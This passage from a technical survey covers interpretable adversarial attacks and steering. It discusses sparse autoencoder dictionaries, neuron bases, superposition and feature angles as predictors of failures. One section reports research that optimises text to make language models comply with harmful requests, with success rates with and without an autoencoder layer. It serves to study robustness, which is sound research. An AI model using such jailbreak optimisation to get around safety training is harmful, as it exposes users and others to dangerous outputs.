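A search that picks the entries with the highest gradient scores can waste part of its allowance when entries overlap. Suppose the gradient is (3, 0, 2) and the entries are (1, 0, 0), (0.8, 0.6, 0) and (0, 0, 1), which score 3, 2.4 and 2. The two top scorers together gain only 3, no more than (1, 0, 0) does alone, while (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1) together gain 3.61. The search does better if it adds one entry at a time and recalculates the scores after each addition, counting only what the chosen entries don't already cover.

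An SAE represents ordinary activations with coefficients that are never negative, and an attack can stay within this range by lowering a coefficient no further than zero. If an entry for politeness has a coefficient of 4, the attack can subtract up to 4. Subtracting 10 may well be more effective, but the entry has never been observed with a coefficient of −6, so its label no longer describes the result.

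The available names depend on the size of the dictionary and on where the researcher intervenes, since each SAE belongs to one layer. Larger dictionaries tend to have narrower entries, and if a dictionary splits a concept among several of them, a cap of three entries may be too low to express that concept fully. Researchers can also choose the concepts first, as Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) did in *AxBench*, and then learn one vector for each from labelled examples. This gives them a dictionary with known labels.

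### Reading a finished vector with an SAE

It may seem simpler to optimise a vector freely and then have an SAE list its entries. Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024), in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, showed that the resulting list can be almost meaningless, even for an ordinary steering vector. Theirs was for corrigibility, a model's willingness to accept correction, in the small chat model Gemma 2 2B. They took multiple-choice questions about changes to the model's behaviour and averaged the difference in activations between the corrigible answer and the other one. They then gave this vector to an SAE, which computes its coefficients as

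z = σ(Wh + b).

Here W measures how well the input h matches each entry, b is a fixed bias for each entry, and σ sets low values to zero. As a control, they also gave the SAE a vector of zeros, which has no content to describe.

| Rank | Entry for the steering vector | Coefficient | Entry for the zero vector | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4888 | 95.04 | 4888 | 89.06 |
| 2 | 15603 | 36.34 | 15603 | 35.94 |
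| 3 | 12695 | 22.64 | 7589 | 19.80 |
| 4 | 7589 | 18.89 | 15471 | 11.84 |
| 5 | 2350 | 11.35 | 2350 | 10.74 |

The readings for the zero vector come entirely from the bias, so the steering vector contributed only about 6 of the 95.04 for entry 4888. Entry 12695, the one clear difference, may be related to corrigibility, but nobody could have picked it out without the control. Entries 4888 and 15603 were also the top entries for the vectors of six other behaviours, including flattery and refusal.

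The bias dominates partly because steering vectors are much shorter than ordinary activations, but making them longer doesn't help. All ordinary activations share a component that is strongly negative in the direction of entry 4888. The SAE learned a large positive bias that cancels this component, so the entry's value on random text is about zero before σ. Subtracting one set of activations from another removes the shared component but not the bias. Doubling the steering vector would therefore raise its reading for entry 4888 from about 95 to about 101, even further from normal.

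An SAE also can't express a decrease. Of the entries active on corrigible or non-corrigible answers, 51.2 per cent were more active on the non-corrigible ones. The steering vector should lower these entries, but the SAE's lowest possible coefficient is zero, so they look irrelevant. Mayne and colleagues found the same problem for all seven behaviours. In each case, between 44 and 58 of the 100 entries that differed most between the two kinds of answer were decreases.

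A decrease in one entry can appear as an increase in another. Entry 14004 was active on non-corrigible answers, so the steering vector points away from it. Entry 3517 was rarely active on either kind of answer, but its direction is nearly opposite to that of entry 14004, with a cosine of −0.82. A step of length 1 away from entry 14004 is therefore also a step of 0.82 towards entry 3517, so entry 3517 appeared in the SAE's decomposition of the vector. Someone reading that decomposition would look for a link between entry 3517 and corrigibility, and would miss the role of entry 14004.

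Some researchers keep the dictionary but calculate the coefficients differently. They search for a few entries whose sum is close to the vector, or start from the SAE's coefficients and improve them by optimisation. This deals with the bias, but it doesn't settle whether "less of 14004" or "more of 3517" is the better description, since both fit the vector about equally well.

Mayne and colleagues propose running the SAE on the activations for each answer separately and then subtracting the coefficients. If an entry's coefficient is 5 for the corrigible answer and 2 for the other, the difference is 3. If the coefficients are 0 and 4, it is −4. The SAE then processes only whole activations, as it was trained to do, and decreases appear as negative numbers. However, two runs introduce two sets of reconstruction errors, and averaging over hundreds of questions may produce a long list of differences.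 They left to future work the crucial test of whether a vector rebuilt from these differences steers like the original.

The same method would suit an attack on activations, since a researcher can run the SAE before and after the attack and compare the coefficients. But a strong attack may push the activations far from the SAE's training data. Optimising within the dictionary avoids the decoding problem because the attack is a list of coefficients from the start.

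Even a correct list may mean different things in different texts. Where entry 14004 is active, the corrigibility vector would mostly lower it, but where that entry is inactive, the same vector might act by raising entry 3517. Mayne and colleagues suggest that the right interpretation of a vector could depend on the activations it is added to, though they didn't test this.

### How strongly dictionary entries steer

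In a 2025 comparison, Wu and colleagues found that steering with single SAE entries worked less well than simpler methods, though later work suggests that much of the gap came from choosing the wrong entries. The 2025 comparison covered 500 concepts at each of two layers in two sizes of Gemma 2. A language model gave each steered answer three grades from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three grades, so grades of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and a zero on any criterion gives zero overall.

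Asking for the concept in the prompt worked best, followed by fine-tuning. Among the internal changes, SAEs did worse than adding the difference between mean activations with and without the concept. This comparison is the most relevant here because both methods add a fixed vector, but only the SAE has to take it from a dictionary learned without labels. However, the difference in means also used 72 examples with the concept and 72 without, so the gap reflects both the SAE's restriction to its dictionary and the other method's use of labelled data.

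*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) argues for better selection of dictionary entries. It distinguishes entries that reflect the input from entries that influence the model's output, and finds that few do both. A label based on the input can therefore lead someone to steer with an entry that has little effect on the output. Keeping only entries that affect the output made SAEs the best of the internal methods at layer 31 of the larger Gemma model and brought them to 90.7 per cent of the best method's performance at layer 20.

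Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, nearly matched the performance of LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that trains a small set of added weights. They used labelled data both to choose the dictionary entries and to name them. They also found that very sparse codes may not be necessary for readable steering. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that choosing the entries most correlated with a behaviour is not the best way to steer. Other entries that point in a similar direction can work about as well, as one would expect if the dictionary had split a concept into several parts.

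This is encouraging for attacks built from a dictionary. The gradient scores each entry by its effect on the model's error, so the search would tend not to select entries that only reflect the input. However, the benchmark measures success at bringing a named concept into an answer, and a dictionary may have a good entry for "bridges" even if no combination of a few entries causes a particular failure.

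### Attacking a model through a dictionary

Saiyed, Sadiekh and Agarwal (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders*, measured something closer to attack strength. They inserted an SAE into one layer of a language model, so that later layers received only its reconstruction of the activations. They then optimised text to make the model comply with harmful requests. The search could choose any text, so the attacks weren't readable, but their effect at that layer had to pass through the dictionary.

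On a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, the attack's loss averaged 0.82 without the SAE and 1.08 with it, an increase of 31 per cent over 218 pairs of runs. A lower loss means a stronger attack. Saiyed and colleagues call this the final loss, although one of their captions indicates that it is an average over the whole search. Across six models, the median success rate fell with the SAE from 55.0 to 19.05 per cent for an attack that follows gradients, and from 19.35 to 9.7 per cent for one that doesn't.

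The dictionary might lack directions that the attack needs, or poorer gradients might make the search miss attacks that exist. The gradient-free attack also weakened, which suggests that poor gradients aren't the only cause. So does another test, in which the researchers optimised attacks against an ordinary Gemma model and then inserted the SAE. The attacks worked 0.9 per cent of the time with an SAE that used about 11 entries at once, and 21.2 per cent with one that used about 310. Poor gradients can't explain these results, because the search never went through the SAE.

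Another possible explanation, besides missing directions, is that optimised text is often fragile and any disturbance to the model might break it. The SAE did disturb the model: with one at layer 5, Gemma complied with 12.2 per cent of harmful requests without any attack. A useful control would replace the SAE with random noise as large as its reconstruction error.

Other results suggest that the cause lies in the search. With the SAE in place, the average cosine similarity between successive gradients rose from 0.50 to 0.80, which Saiyed and colleagues interpret as stagnation. When they ran the search three times as long, attacks optimised on the Llama model with the SAE worked on the ordinary version 64 per cent of the time instead of 24, so the shorter search had missed much stronger attacks. For Gemma, the rate rose only from 32 to 38 per cent. The most helpful figure would be the longer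 search's success rate against the model with the SAE still in place.

Saiyed and colleagues argue that the protection doesn't come from hidden gradients, because the attacker can calculate gradients through the SAE. But even an exact gradient can be unhelpful, because an inactive entry contributes nothing to it until a change in the text activates that entry. If 11 entries are active at a token, the gradient there can combine at most 11 directions, even though the dictionary has thousands. Sparsity therefore hides directions that a bigger change could reach, so the sparsity and hidden-gradient explanations partly overlap.

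An attack that adds Dz directly would make it easier to separate the possible causes of a weaker attack. An SAE has more dictionary entries than the activations have dimensions, so with signed coefficients and no cap on the number of entries used, the dictionary can normally express any change to the activations. If a thorough search found weaker attacks as the cap fell to 100, 10 and 3 entries, the cap would be the likely cause.

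### Labels that small edits can change

A short list of entries explains an attack only if their labels are correct. Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, tested how easily someone could make an SAE's readings misleading. They took pairs of unrelated short texts, such as a harmful request and a harmless one, and optimised a one-token change to the first text.

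One token could nearly double the number of top entries that the text shared with the unrelated text. When the aim was only to disrupt the reading, the text kept roughly 20 to 30 per cent of its original top entries. The researchers could also switch on or off more than 60 per cent of the individual entries they targeted. They consistently failed only with the entries that were initially least active, many of which probably never become active on any text.

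The model's own activations seemed much less affected. Li and colleagues trained simple classifiers on these activations to detect a broad property of each text, such as whether it was harmful or whether a review was positive. After the edits, the classifiers' miss rate rose by at most 4.5 percentage points, and usually by less. This shows that the broad property survived, but the activations may still have changed considerably. One word can change a lot of detail in a 15-word sentence without changing whether it is harmful, and an SAE should register some of that detail.

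Replacing a word with a synonym is a fairer test because it barely changes the meaning. It still removed about 30 per cent of the overlap in top entries, but it never switched any of the individually targeted entries on or off. The full list of active entries is therefore fairly unstable, but a particular entry may be stable under ordinary rewording and still be vulnerable to an optimised token.

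People usually label an entry by looking at the texts that activate it most. If an unrelated token can also activate it, a high reading after an attack on text is weak evidence that the model is representing the labelled concept. An attack that adds entries directly doesn't need text to activate them. Its effect depends on how later layers respond to the entries, which labels based on inputs don't describe. Before trusting an explanation from such an attack, a researcher should add each entry on its own and check that the output changes in the way its label implies.

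It also helps to run the attack on an untrained network as a control, since there is nothing to find in it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) points out that SAEs and several other methods can give plausible explanations of networks with random weights. (The title refers to a brain scan in which a dead salmon appeared to respond to human emotions.) If the attack on the untrained network produces an equally convincing list of entries, the list for the trained network deserves little trust.

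### Finding the few concepts that must change

An SAE is meant to describe everything in the activations, but an attack needs only the concepts that affect one behaviour. *Causal Differentiating Concepts* (Goyal, Daumé and colleagues, 2025) starts from the behaviour. In its main example, a model predicts from a short biography whether the person earns a six-figure salary. It predicts yes for high-paying jobs and no for low-paying ones, but for jobs in the middle, its prediction depends on the person's gender. This gives four groups of biographies that differ in two concepts, occupation and gender.

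Their method compresses the model's final activations into a few numbers, written τ(x) for a text x. These numbers must be enough to predict the behaviour. The method also assumes that some examples from suitable pairs of groups differ in only one concept. For groups k and l, it therefore tries to minimise

‖τ(x from l) − τ(x from k) − δ‖²,

where δ may have only one non-zero number. It tries several pairs of examples and uses the one that fits best, so most pairs may differ in other ways. If a change of occupation alone takes someone from one group to another, this pushes occupation into a single coordinate.

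Goyal and colleagues scored how well each number captured just one true concept, where 1 is perfect. On activations from a Llama model, their method scored 0.86. A similar method without the rule about single changes predicted the behaviour fairly well but scored only 0.05. The best SAE score was 0.76, but getting it required knowing the true concepts when choosing entries. Choosing the two entries that best predicted the behaviour gave at most 0.49.

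The comparison favours the new method, because SAEs aren't trained to predict this behaviour. The researchers also generated the salary decisions from occupation and gender, so they knew a short explanation existed. When they applied the method to a real behaviour, refusals by Llama, it separated the prompts along two directions that they interpreted as harmfulness and topic. There was no known answer to check this result against. They have not yet used the directions for steering, but an attack could search among a few such directions instead of the thousands in an SAE.

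### Neurons as a ready-made dictionary

Researchers may not need to train a dictionary. Each layer of a language model has thousands of neurons, and each active neuron adds a fixed vector to the activations, multiplied by how strongly the neuron fires. These output vectors already form a dictionary, with no reconstruction error because the model itself uses them. Most researchers had given up on neurons because a single neuron often seemed to respond to several unrelated things. But Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons can describe a model's computations as sparsely as SAEs do.

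In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, argued that most neurons are readable too. Cammarata examined each neuron's positive and negative activations separately in the model Qwen3-32B. About 90 per cent of these "poles" had one main function, about 7 per cent had two related functions, and only 2 to 4 per cent remained unexplained. Many of the apparently unrelated functions had developed from one another. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally also "do it yourself", which doesn't contain the sequence "iy".

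Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis and notes that the percentages depend on what counts as one job and on the cutoff for weak activations. If the hypothesis is broadly right, it would help with the problem of signs in SAEs. A neuron's activation can be negative as well as positive, and each sign can have its own label.

Anthropic researchers reached a similar view in November by looking at what neurons add to the output as well as what makes them fire. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron in a Llama model adds the name "John" when the text concerns John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and also when it concerns who wrote the Gospel of John. These inputs look unrelated, and an automatic description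 of them doesn't mention John, but the neuron has the same effect each time. An attack acts through a neuron's effect on the output, so labels based on outputs are more useful for explaining the attack.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, used the output vectors for steering and found them about as effective as trained methods. This suggests that choosing from the model's own neurons needn't weaken the steering much, at least for the behaviours they tried. The restriction may be a greater drawback for facts, because making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons. Most of those neurons represented related concepts, so the explanation would be readable but long.

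Researchers disagree about how many neurons are needed. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the companion paper to Cammarata's essay, calls neurons sparse, easy to describe and predictable. In the model tested for sparsity, keeping the strongest 320 of 4,096 neurons in each layer's selected parts raised the prediction loss by only 2.9 per cent. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) allowed the same increase in 23 models and counted the neurons each one needed per token. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, but the number rose about twentyfold.

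These counts cover everything a model does with a token. A model may need thousands of neurons to predict ordinary text and still fail when someone changes three of them. The labels also come mostly from ordinary text, and a neuron that fits its label there may not fit it under attack, as with Dong and colleagues' bird-head neuron.

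## Predicting failures from the angles between features

Researchers may be able to explain a noise-like attack without restricting it if they know how the model's features overlap. Suppose a hundred features have nothing to do with flies, but each overlaps slightly with the direction a classifier uses for "fly". Raising them all slightly raises the "fly" score a lot. The result looks like noise because the features have nothing else in common. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* proposes that this is why ordinary attacks look meaningless. If so, someone who knew the angles between all the features could explain what each part of the noise does.

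### The best attack in a plane

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, worked out the best attack on a simple linear model. (The 2025 version of the paper had the title *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition*.) In this model, each input feature i moves the activations along a direction vᵢ. The score for a class is the dot product of the activations with that class's own direction, w. Changing feature i by δᵢ therefore changes A's lead over B by δᵢ times vᵢ · (w_A − w_B). If the budget limits the length of the whole change, the best attack towards A sets

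δᵢ ∝ vᵢ · (w_A − w_B),

where ∝ means "proportional to". These dot products are the gradient coefficients of the first worked example, so the formula doesn't describe a new kind of attack. It shows that the coefficients depend on the angles between features.

In a model with only two activations, class A might point at 0 degrees and class B at 90, so w_A = (1, 0) and w_B = (0, 1). Suppose an unrelated feature, such as stripes, points at 30 degrees, which is (0.866, 0.5). One unit of stripes then adds 0.866 to A's score and 0.5 to B's, so it favours A over B by 0.366.

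Suppose an input contains 0.8 units of evidence for A, 1 unit for B and no stripes. The model correctly answers B, with a lead of 0.2. Adding 0.6 units of stripes shifts the balance by 0.22 toward A, so the model answers A even though the evidence for the two classes hasn't changed.

One unrelated feature adds little to the strongest attack. With a budget of 1 and no unrelated features, the best attack raises A's evidence and lowers B's equally, for a gain of √2, or 1.41. Including the stripes raises the gain to only 1.46. But with 100 unrelated features at the same angle, the gain is 3.92, and 87 per cent of the change's squared length goes into those features.

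The best attack depends on the exact angle of the stripes feature. At 45 degrees the stripes would favour neither class, and the best attack would not change them. At −45 degrees they would favour A by 1.41 per unit, and the attack would change them more than the evidence for A or B. Stevinson and colleagues use these two arrangements, which both pack three features into two dimensions, to show that crowding alone doesn't determine an attack.

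An explanation of this kind lists features, each with a coefficient. Like any description made after an attack, it does not weaken the attack but may be very long. It also requires knowing the direction of every feature that matters. Researchers can read the class directions from a classifier's last layer, but elsewhere they would have to find the directions first, for example with SAEs.

### Changing the overlap in toy models

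Stevinson and colleagues tested the formula on small networks that receive evidence for k classes, compress it into m numbers and then predict which class has the most evidence in total. In this task, the right answer can be recalculated after an attack, so a change that really gives B the most evidence doesn't count as fooling the model.

Attacks by projected gradient descent had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with the formula's prediction. A high similarity is expected, because the network is linear and the attack follows the gradient, which is nearly what the formula gives. In a replication by other researchers, random changes that happened to fool the smallest network had an average cosine of 0.64 with the prediction, though this fell to 0.21 for the largest. Attacks without direct access to the gradient are a better test. One that estimates the gradient by trial and error had a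 cosine of 0.79 to 0.86 on the two larger networks.

The more convincing experiments changed the amount of overlap. The table gives the share of inputs that the networks got wrong under attack.

| Classes per dimension | Errors with 2 dimensions | Errors with 5 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3% | 8.0% |
| 2 | 24.2% | 12.8% |
| 3 | 69.0% | 41.0% |
| 4 | 88.9% | 66.5% |

Adding classes also makes the task harder, because the runner-up tends to be closer to the winner. But that can't be the whole explanation, since the network with 10 classes in five dimensions did far better than the one with 8 classes in two. Errors also rose steadily in the replication, though the figures were somewhat different.

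In another experiment, Stevinson and colleagues forced one class to stay at right angles to all the others during training. Attacks between the other classes then did not change the evidence for that class. The formula predicts this because the dot product is zero.

The angles also help explain why some attacks transfer, or work on models they weren't optimised against. Two models with the same angles between their features have the same best attack, even if one model's activations are a rotated version of the other's. Separately trained networks arranged uncorrelated input features differently, and only 5 per cent of attacks transferred between them. Strong correlations in the data made every network arrange the features in nearly the same way, and 98 per cent of attacks then transferred. An explanation based on one model's angles may therefore hold for another model trained on similar data,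 but someone would have to compare the angles first.

The toy models in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* are trained to compress 100 features into 20 numbers and then reconstruct them. When the features were active less often, the models packed more of them into the same space and became more vulnerable to attack. Vulnerability dipped only when features formed pairs pointing in opposite directions.

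The same paper also tested the reverse effect by training the toy models on attacked inputs, which made them represent fewer features per dimension. In one pair of models chosen for illustration, the ordinary model's features overlapped about twice as much as the robust model's. The robust models withstood attacks better than their level of superposition would suggest, which led to the conjecture that some arrangements of features are safer than others. The stripes at 45 and −45 degrees show how the arrangement could affect safety.

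### From toy models to image classifiers

The evidence from full-sized networks is weaker because nobody has a way to turn superposition up or down in them. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* compares versions of ResNet18 with different amounts of training on attacked images. SAEs with the same number of active entries reconstructed the more robust versions' activations more accurately, which the paper interprets as a sign of less superposition. However, a robust network may instead discard more of an image's detail, which would make its activations easier to compress by any method. Trying a compression method that doesn't model overlapping features would help separate the two explanations.

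*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) estimates how many features a network represents from how an SAE's activity spreads over its entries. Training on attacked inputs reduced this number when the task was hard for a network of that size, but could increase it when the task was easy. Some networks became more robust while representing more features, so less superposition can't be the only way to make a network robust.

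Stevinson and colleagues inserted a narrow layer just before the class scores in vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of small patches. For each successful attack, they measured how much it raised or lowered the score of every class other than the original and the target. One attack that changed the model's prediction from truck to car, for example, also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship". They then compared these changes with those predicted from the class directions. The average correlation between the predicted and actual changes was 0.89 when the ten classes of CIFAR-10 were compressed into two dimensions, but only 0.16 when the layer had ten dimensions.

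These results show that overlap shapes an attack's side effects, but not that it makes the attack possible. When ten scores depend on the same two numbers, raising one score must move the others in a nearly fixed pattern, whatever made the network vulnerable.

Another of their measurements counts against overlap between classes as the main cause. Widening the layer from two dimensions to ten reduced the average overlap between class directions from 0.61 to 0.12. A similar change removed nearly all the vulnerability in the toy model, but in the vision transformers it raised accuracy under attack only from 11.5 to 13.8 per cent, while accuracy on clean images rose from about 58 to 89 per cent. Stevinson and colleagues reasonably present the low accuracy under attack as evidence that the vulnerability doesn't come from a lack of capacity, but it is equally strong evidence against an explanation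 based on class directions. Features in earlier layers may still overlap and cause the errors, but the experiment didn't measure those.

The predictable arrangement may also disappear in more accurate classifiers. A classifier built from a transformer pretrained on millions of images reached nearly 100 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10. Its class directions were almost evenly spaced, in an order that varied randomly between training runs.

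Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is enough to create adversarial examples, and accept that there are other causes. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* suggests that it may be the main cause, but acknowledges that its experiments can't measure how much superposition contributes in real models.

### Building a failure from ordinary features

Angles can also help predict failures that people can interpret. In the digit classifier that Wilkinson and Anley studied, one branch of the network compresses all the features into two dimensions, where the directions for 5s lie between those for 3s and those for 0s. When they added an image that strongly activates a feature of 3s to one that strongly activates a feature of 0s, this branch classified the sum as a 5 with high confidence.

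The network's other branch, which used the same features without squeezing them, weakly favoured 3. This control shows that the squeezing produced the 5. The example is a little artificial, because a 3 on top of a 0 has no correct label, but the researchers had predicted the specific wrong answer from the angles, without needing an optimiser.

### Naming bad combinations in advance

*Adversarial Concept Search* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the angles between features to predict which combinations of concepts a language model will get wrong. It ranks combinations by how much their concepts overlap inside the model, using only examples of each concept separately, and despite its name it doesn't attack anything. This could save a developer a lot of work. If the angles suggest that the model will do badly on, say, notable deaths in Russian, the developer can translate those facts first,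 before paying to translate a whole collection.

The ranking uses a score called compositional interference. If a combination involves n directions a₁, a₂, …, the score is

CI = the largest value, over all i, of (1/n) · Σ |cos(aᵢ, aⱼ)|, where the sum runs over every j other than i.

Suppose three directions have absolute cosines of 0.6 between the first and second, 0.3 between the first and third, and 0.1 between the second and third. The totals for the three directions are 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, so the score is 0.9/3, or 0.3. If all three were at right angles, the score would be zero.

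The theory behind the score comes from compressed sensing, the study of how to recover a signal from few measurements. If only a few features are active at once, an ideal decoder can recover them exactly even when they overlap. With noise, recovery becomes less reliable as the overlap grows. Lu and colleagues assume that the later layers of a language model are imperfect decoders, so these layers should confuse overlapping concepts more often.

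To estimate the directions, the researchers record the model's activations on inputs that each contain one part of the combination. For the question "What is the birth year of the author of *1984*?", they would use one prompt about the author of *1984* and another about the birth year of George Orwell.

Raw activations give misleading angles because they also reflect the format and general subject of a prompt. Suppose two prompts of the same type produce the activations (10, 1, 0) and (10, 0, 1). Their cosine is 0.99, which suggests that the concepts overlap almost completely, but this similarity comes entirely from the 10 that all prompts of that type share. If the average for the type is (10, 0, 0), subtracting it leaves (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), which are at right angles.

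Lu and colleagues therefore sort the prompts into clusters and subtract each cluster's average. Without this step, higher scores on multi-step questions went with slightly more correct answers, the opposite of what the theory predicts. Within each pair of clusters, higher scores did go with fewer correct answers, but differences between the pairs hid this when the researchers combined all the questions.

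### How well the ranking works

The researchers measured the ranking by the area under its precision-recall curve. At each point in the ranking, precision is the share of combinations flagged so far that fail, and recall is the share of all failures flagged so far. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one scores about the same as the model's failure rate, so a high score means little unless that rate is known.

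The researchers first trained small models on SCAN, a set of artificial commands such as "jump twice" that a model has to translate into sequences of actions. They trained each model on only some of the possible commands. They then tested existing language models on two-step questions and on facts in ten languages, in both cases using only examples where the model could answer the separate parts. For the facts, they took one direction from the question in English and represented the other language with a set of directions taken from ordinary text.

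| Task and model | Accuracy | Random ranking | Ranking by overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCAN, 12 dimensions, 4% of commands in training | 70.3% | 0.297 | 0.459 |
| SCAN, 8 dimensions, 8% of commands | 46.8% | 0.532 | 0.572 |
| SCAN, 64 dimensions, 8% of commands | 95.7% | 0.043 | 0.146 |
| Two-step questions, Llama-3.2-3B | 21.6% | 0.784 | 0.873 |
| Two-step questions, OLMo-7B | 21.4% | 0.786 | 0.836 |
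| Two-step questions, Qwen2.5-14B | 39.7% | 0.603 | 0.699 |
| Facts in Dutch, Llama-3.2-3B | 78.1% | 0.219 | 0.419 |
| Facts in Korean, Llama-3.2-3B | 29.0% | 0.710 | 0.769 |
| Facts in Chinese, Qwen2.5-14B | 76.3% | 0.237 | 0.226 |

On two-step questions, the ranking for Llama closed about two fifths of the gap between a random ranking and a perfect one. When the cluster averages weren't subtracted, it scored 0.778, slightly worse than random. For facts, the ranking beat the baseline in all ten languages with Llama-3.2-3B, and in 19 of 20 cases with two other models. The exception was Chinese on Qwen, which was trained on a lot of Chinese text. Lu and colleagues suggest that Qwen may recall some facts directly in Chinese, so the angle to the English version wouldn't matter.

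The score is still a weak guide to any single question, with a correlation of only −0.21 with whether Llama answered a two-step question correctly. For OLMo and Qwen, the trend was also inconsistent within roughly the top tenth of the ranking, so the highest-scoring combinations weren't reliably the hardest. This is a problem for developers with little money for testing, who would start with those combinations. The researchers suggest that very similar features may sometimes help each other, an effect that isn't captured by the score, which discards the sign of each cosine.

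### A prediction compared with an attack

A readable attack can show that a feature causes an error. When Casper and colleagues pasted a traffic light, and nothing else, next to a bee, the label changed. Adversarial Concept Search changes nothing, so it can't establish a cause in this way. It also doesn't predict which wrong answer the model will give.

Predicting failures from the angles between features has the advantage of covering inputs nobody has tried. A ranking of untested combinations can be tested just by asking the model the questions, whereas an explanation of an attack needs a further experiment, such as the one with the traffic light.

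The ranking isn't completely independent of such tests, though, because Lu and colleagues used a tenth of the combined examples to choose which layer to measure, usually one near the middle of the model. They also found the clusters for the main Llama experiments by looking at plots. For the other models they used an automatic method, which is more convincing because it leaves less room for choosing clusters that happen to work.

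### Whether the angles cause the failures

Rare or difficult concepts might have poorly separated directions and also be harder to combine, in which case the angles would predict failure without causing it. The researchers could check this best on SCAN, where they knew all the training data. Their score correlated more strongly with the models' errors than word frequency or co-occurrence did in 11 of 13 settings, and it generally still predicted errors among commands of equal length. They couldn't make the same comparison for the large language models, because the training data is usually private or too large to count.

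Another test on SCAN used 75 models trained on the same commands from different random starting points. For each model, Lu and colleagues compared the ranking based on its own angles with the 74 rankings based on the other models' angles. If a model's own angles predicted its failures no better than the other models' angles did, its own ranking would place 38th out of 75 on average, counting up from the worst, but it placed 42nd. The difference is statistically clear but small, which suggests that much of the ranking's success comes from something these models share, possibly a common arrangement of features or a property of the commands that makes certain combinations hard for any model.

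Savietto, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models*, report a similar link between overlap and errors in models that answer questions about images. They also checked that the models use these directions. In one example, they removed the part of the activations along the direction for "red" and added the same amount along the direction for "blue". The model then described a red rose as blue.

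This shows that the directions affect the model's output, but not that the angle between them causes mistakes. A test of that would change the angle between two concepts without changing the rest of the model, then measure whether the model became better or worse at combining them. The toy experiment that kept one class at right angles to the others comes close to this test. Lu and colleagues measured angles in large models but didn't change them.

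Adversarial Concept Search also depends on people to supply the concepts and examples of each. For a two-step question, they must know the intermediate answer, such as George Orwell, before they can write the second prompt. The method can rank every pair of concepts on their list, but it can't add new concepts. It would have missed errors like the ones that cartoon frogs and bare feet caused in PaliGemma, unless someone had already listed frogs and feet as concepts.

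## How much attack strength readability costs, and when it is worth paying

Some readability restrictions have not weakened attacks at all, while others have removed nearly all of their effect. Measuring this loss requires adding a restriction and keeping everything else the same. Few researchers have done this, because most wanted to build a better attack or train a better classifier. The table lists the figures they reported. Each row has its own measure of strength, so numbers can only be compared within a row.

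| Restriction | Result with it | Result without it | Same budget? | What a person could learn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few groups of pixels, ImageNet (Xu and colleagues) | Change of length 1.06 | Change of length 0.679 | Not fixed; every attack succeeded | Which regions are sensitive |
| Connected groups instead of single pixels (ATOS) | 666 pixels | 98 pixels | Not fixed; every attack succeeded | Which regions are sensitive |
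| Patches that a generator can draw (Casper and colleagues, 2021) | Stronger | Weakest of seven versions | Yes | Coloured circles help to turn a bee into a fly |
| Natural images instead of generated patches, unrelated classes (SNAFUE) | 1 patch in 1,000 worked on at least half of the photographs | Most patches did | Probably | Very little for these classes |
| Movement towards ten nearby words (Sato and colleagues) | 6.08% errors after training | 6.12% | No, 15 against 5 | Changing "this" to "that" can flip a review |
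| Movement towards one nearby word, in a quarter of the words (Barham and Feizi) | 6.46% errors after training | 6.42% | No, 25 against 5 | Which replacements to test |
| Soft prompt tied to an unrelated text (Khashabi and colleagues) | 91.9% accuracy | 92.4% | Yes | Something false |
| Five-token prompt with a fluency penalty (Patel and colleagues) | 71% accuracy | 81% | Yes | Nothing |
| Text attack that must act through a sparse autoencoder (Saiyed and colleagues) | 19.05% success | 55.0% | Yes | Nothing, because the text was unreadable |
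| Steering vectors at exact right angles (deep causal transcoding) | Weaker | Stronger | Probably | Some nameable behaviours, with duplicates |

A small loss of attack strength isn't always a good sign, as the misleading soft prompts show. The two rows on training give a classifier's error rate on ordinary film reviews, not attack strength, so lower is better.

A lesser-known experiment by Xu and colleagues comes much closer to measuring how much strength an attack loses when it is made readable. They attacked a digit classifier trained to resist attacks, and limited both the grouped attack and the Carlini–Wagner attack to the same maximum change per pixel.

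| Largest change allowed per pixel | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success, grouped attack | 1% | 2% | 10% | 99% |
| Success, Carlini–Wagner | 1% | 2% | 10% | 96% |

The grouped attack changed an average of 279 of the image's 784 pixels, while the other attack changed 723. The restriction did not weaken the attack at any of the four budgets. But a change to more than a third of the image is still far from one a person could name.

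### Three causes of an apparent price

A readable attack can do worse than an unrestricted one because the model has no strong failure that readable text can trigger, because the search missed one, or because the two attacks didn't have comparable budgets. Only the first of these is a fact about the model.

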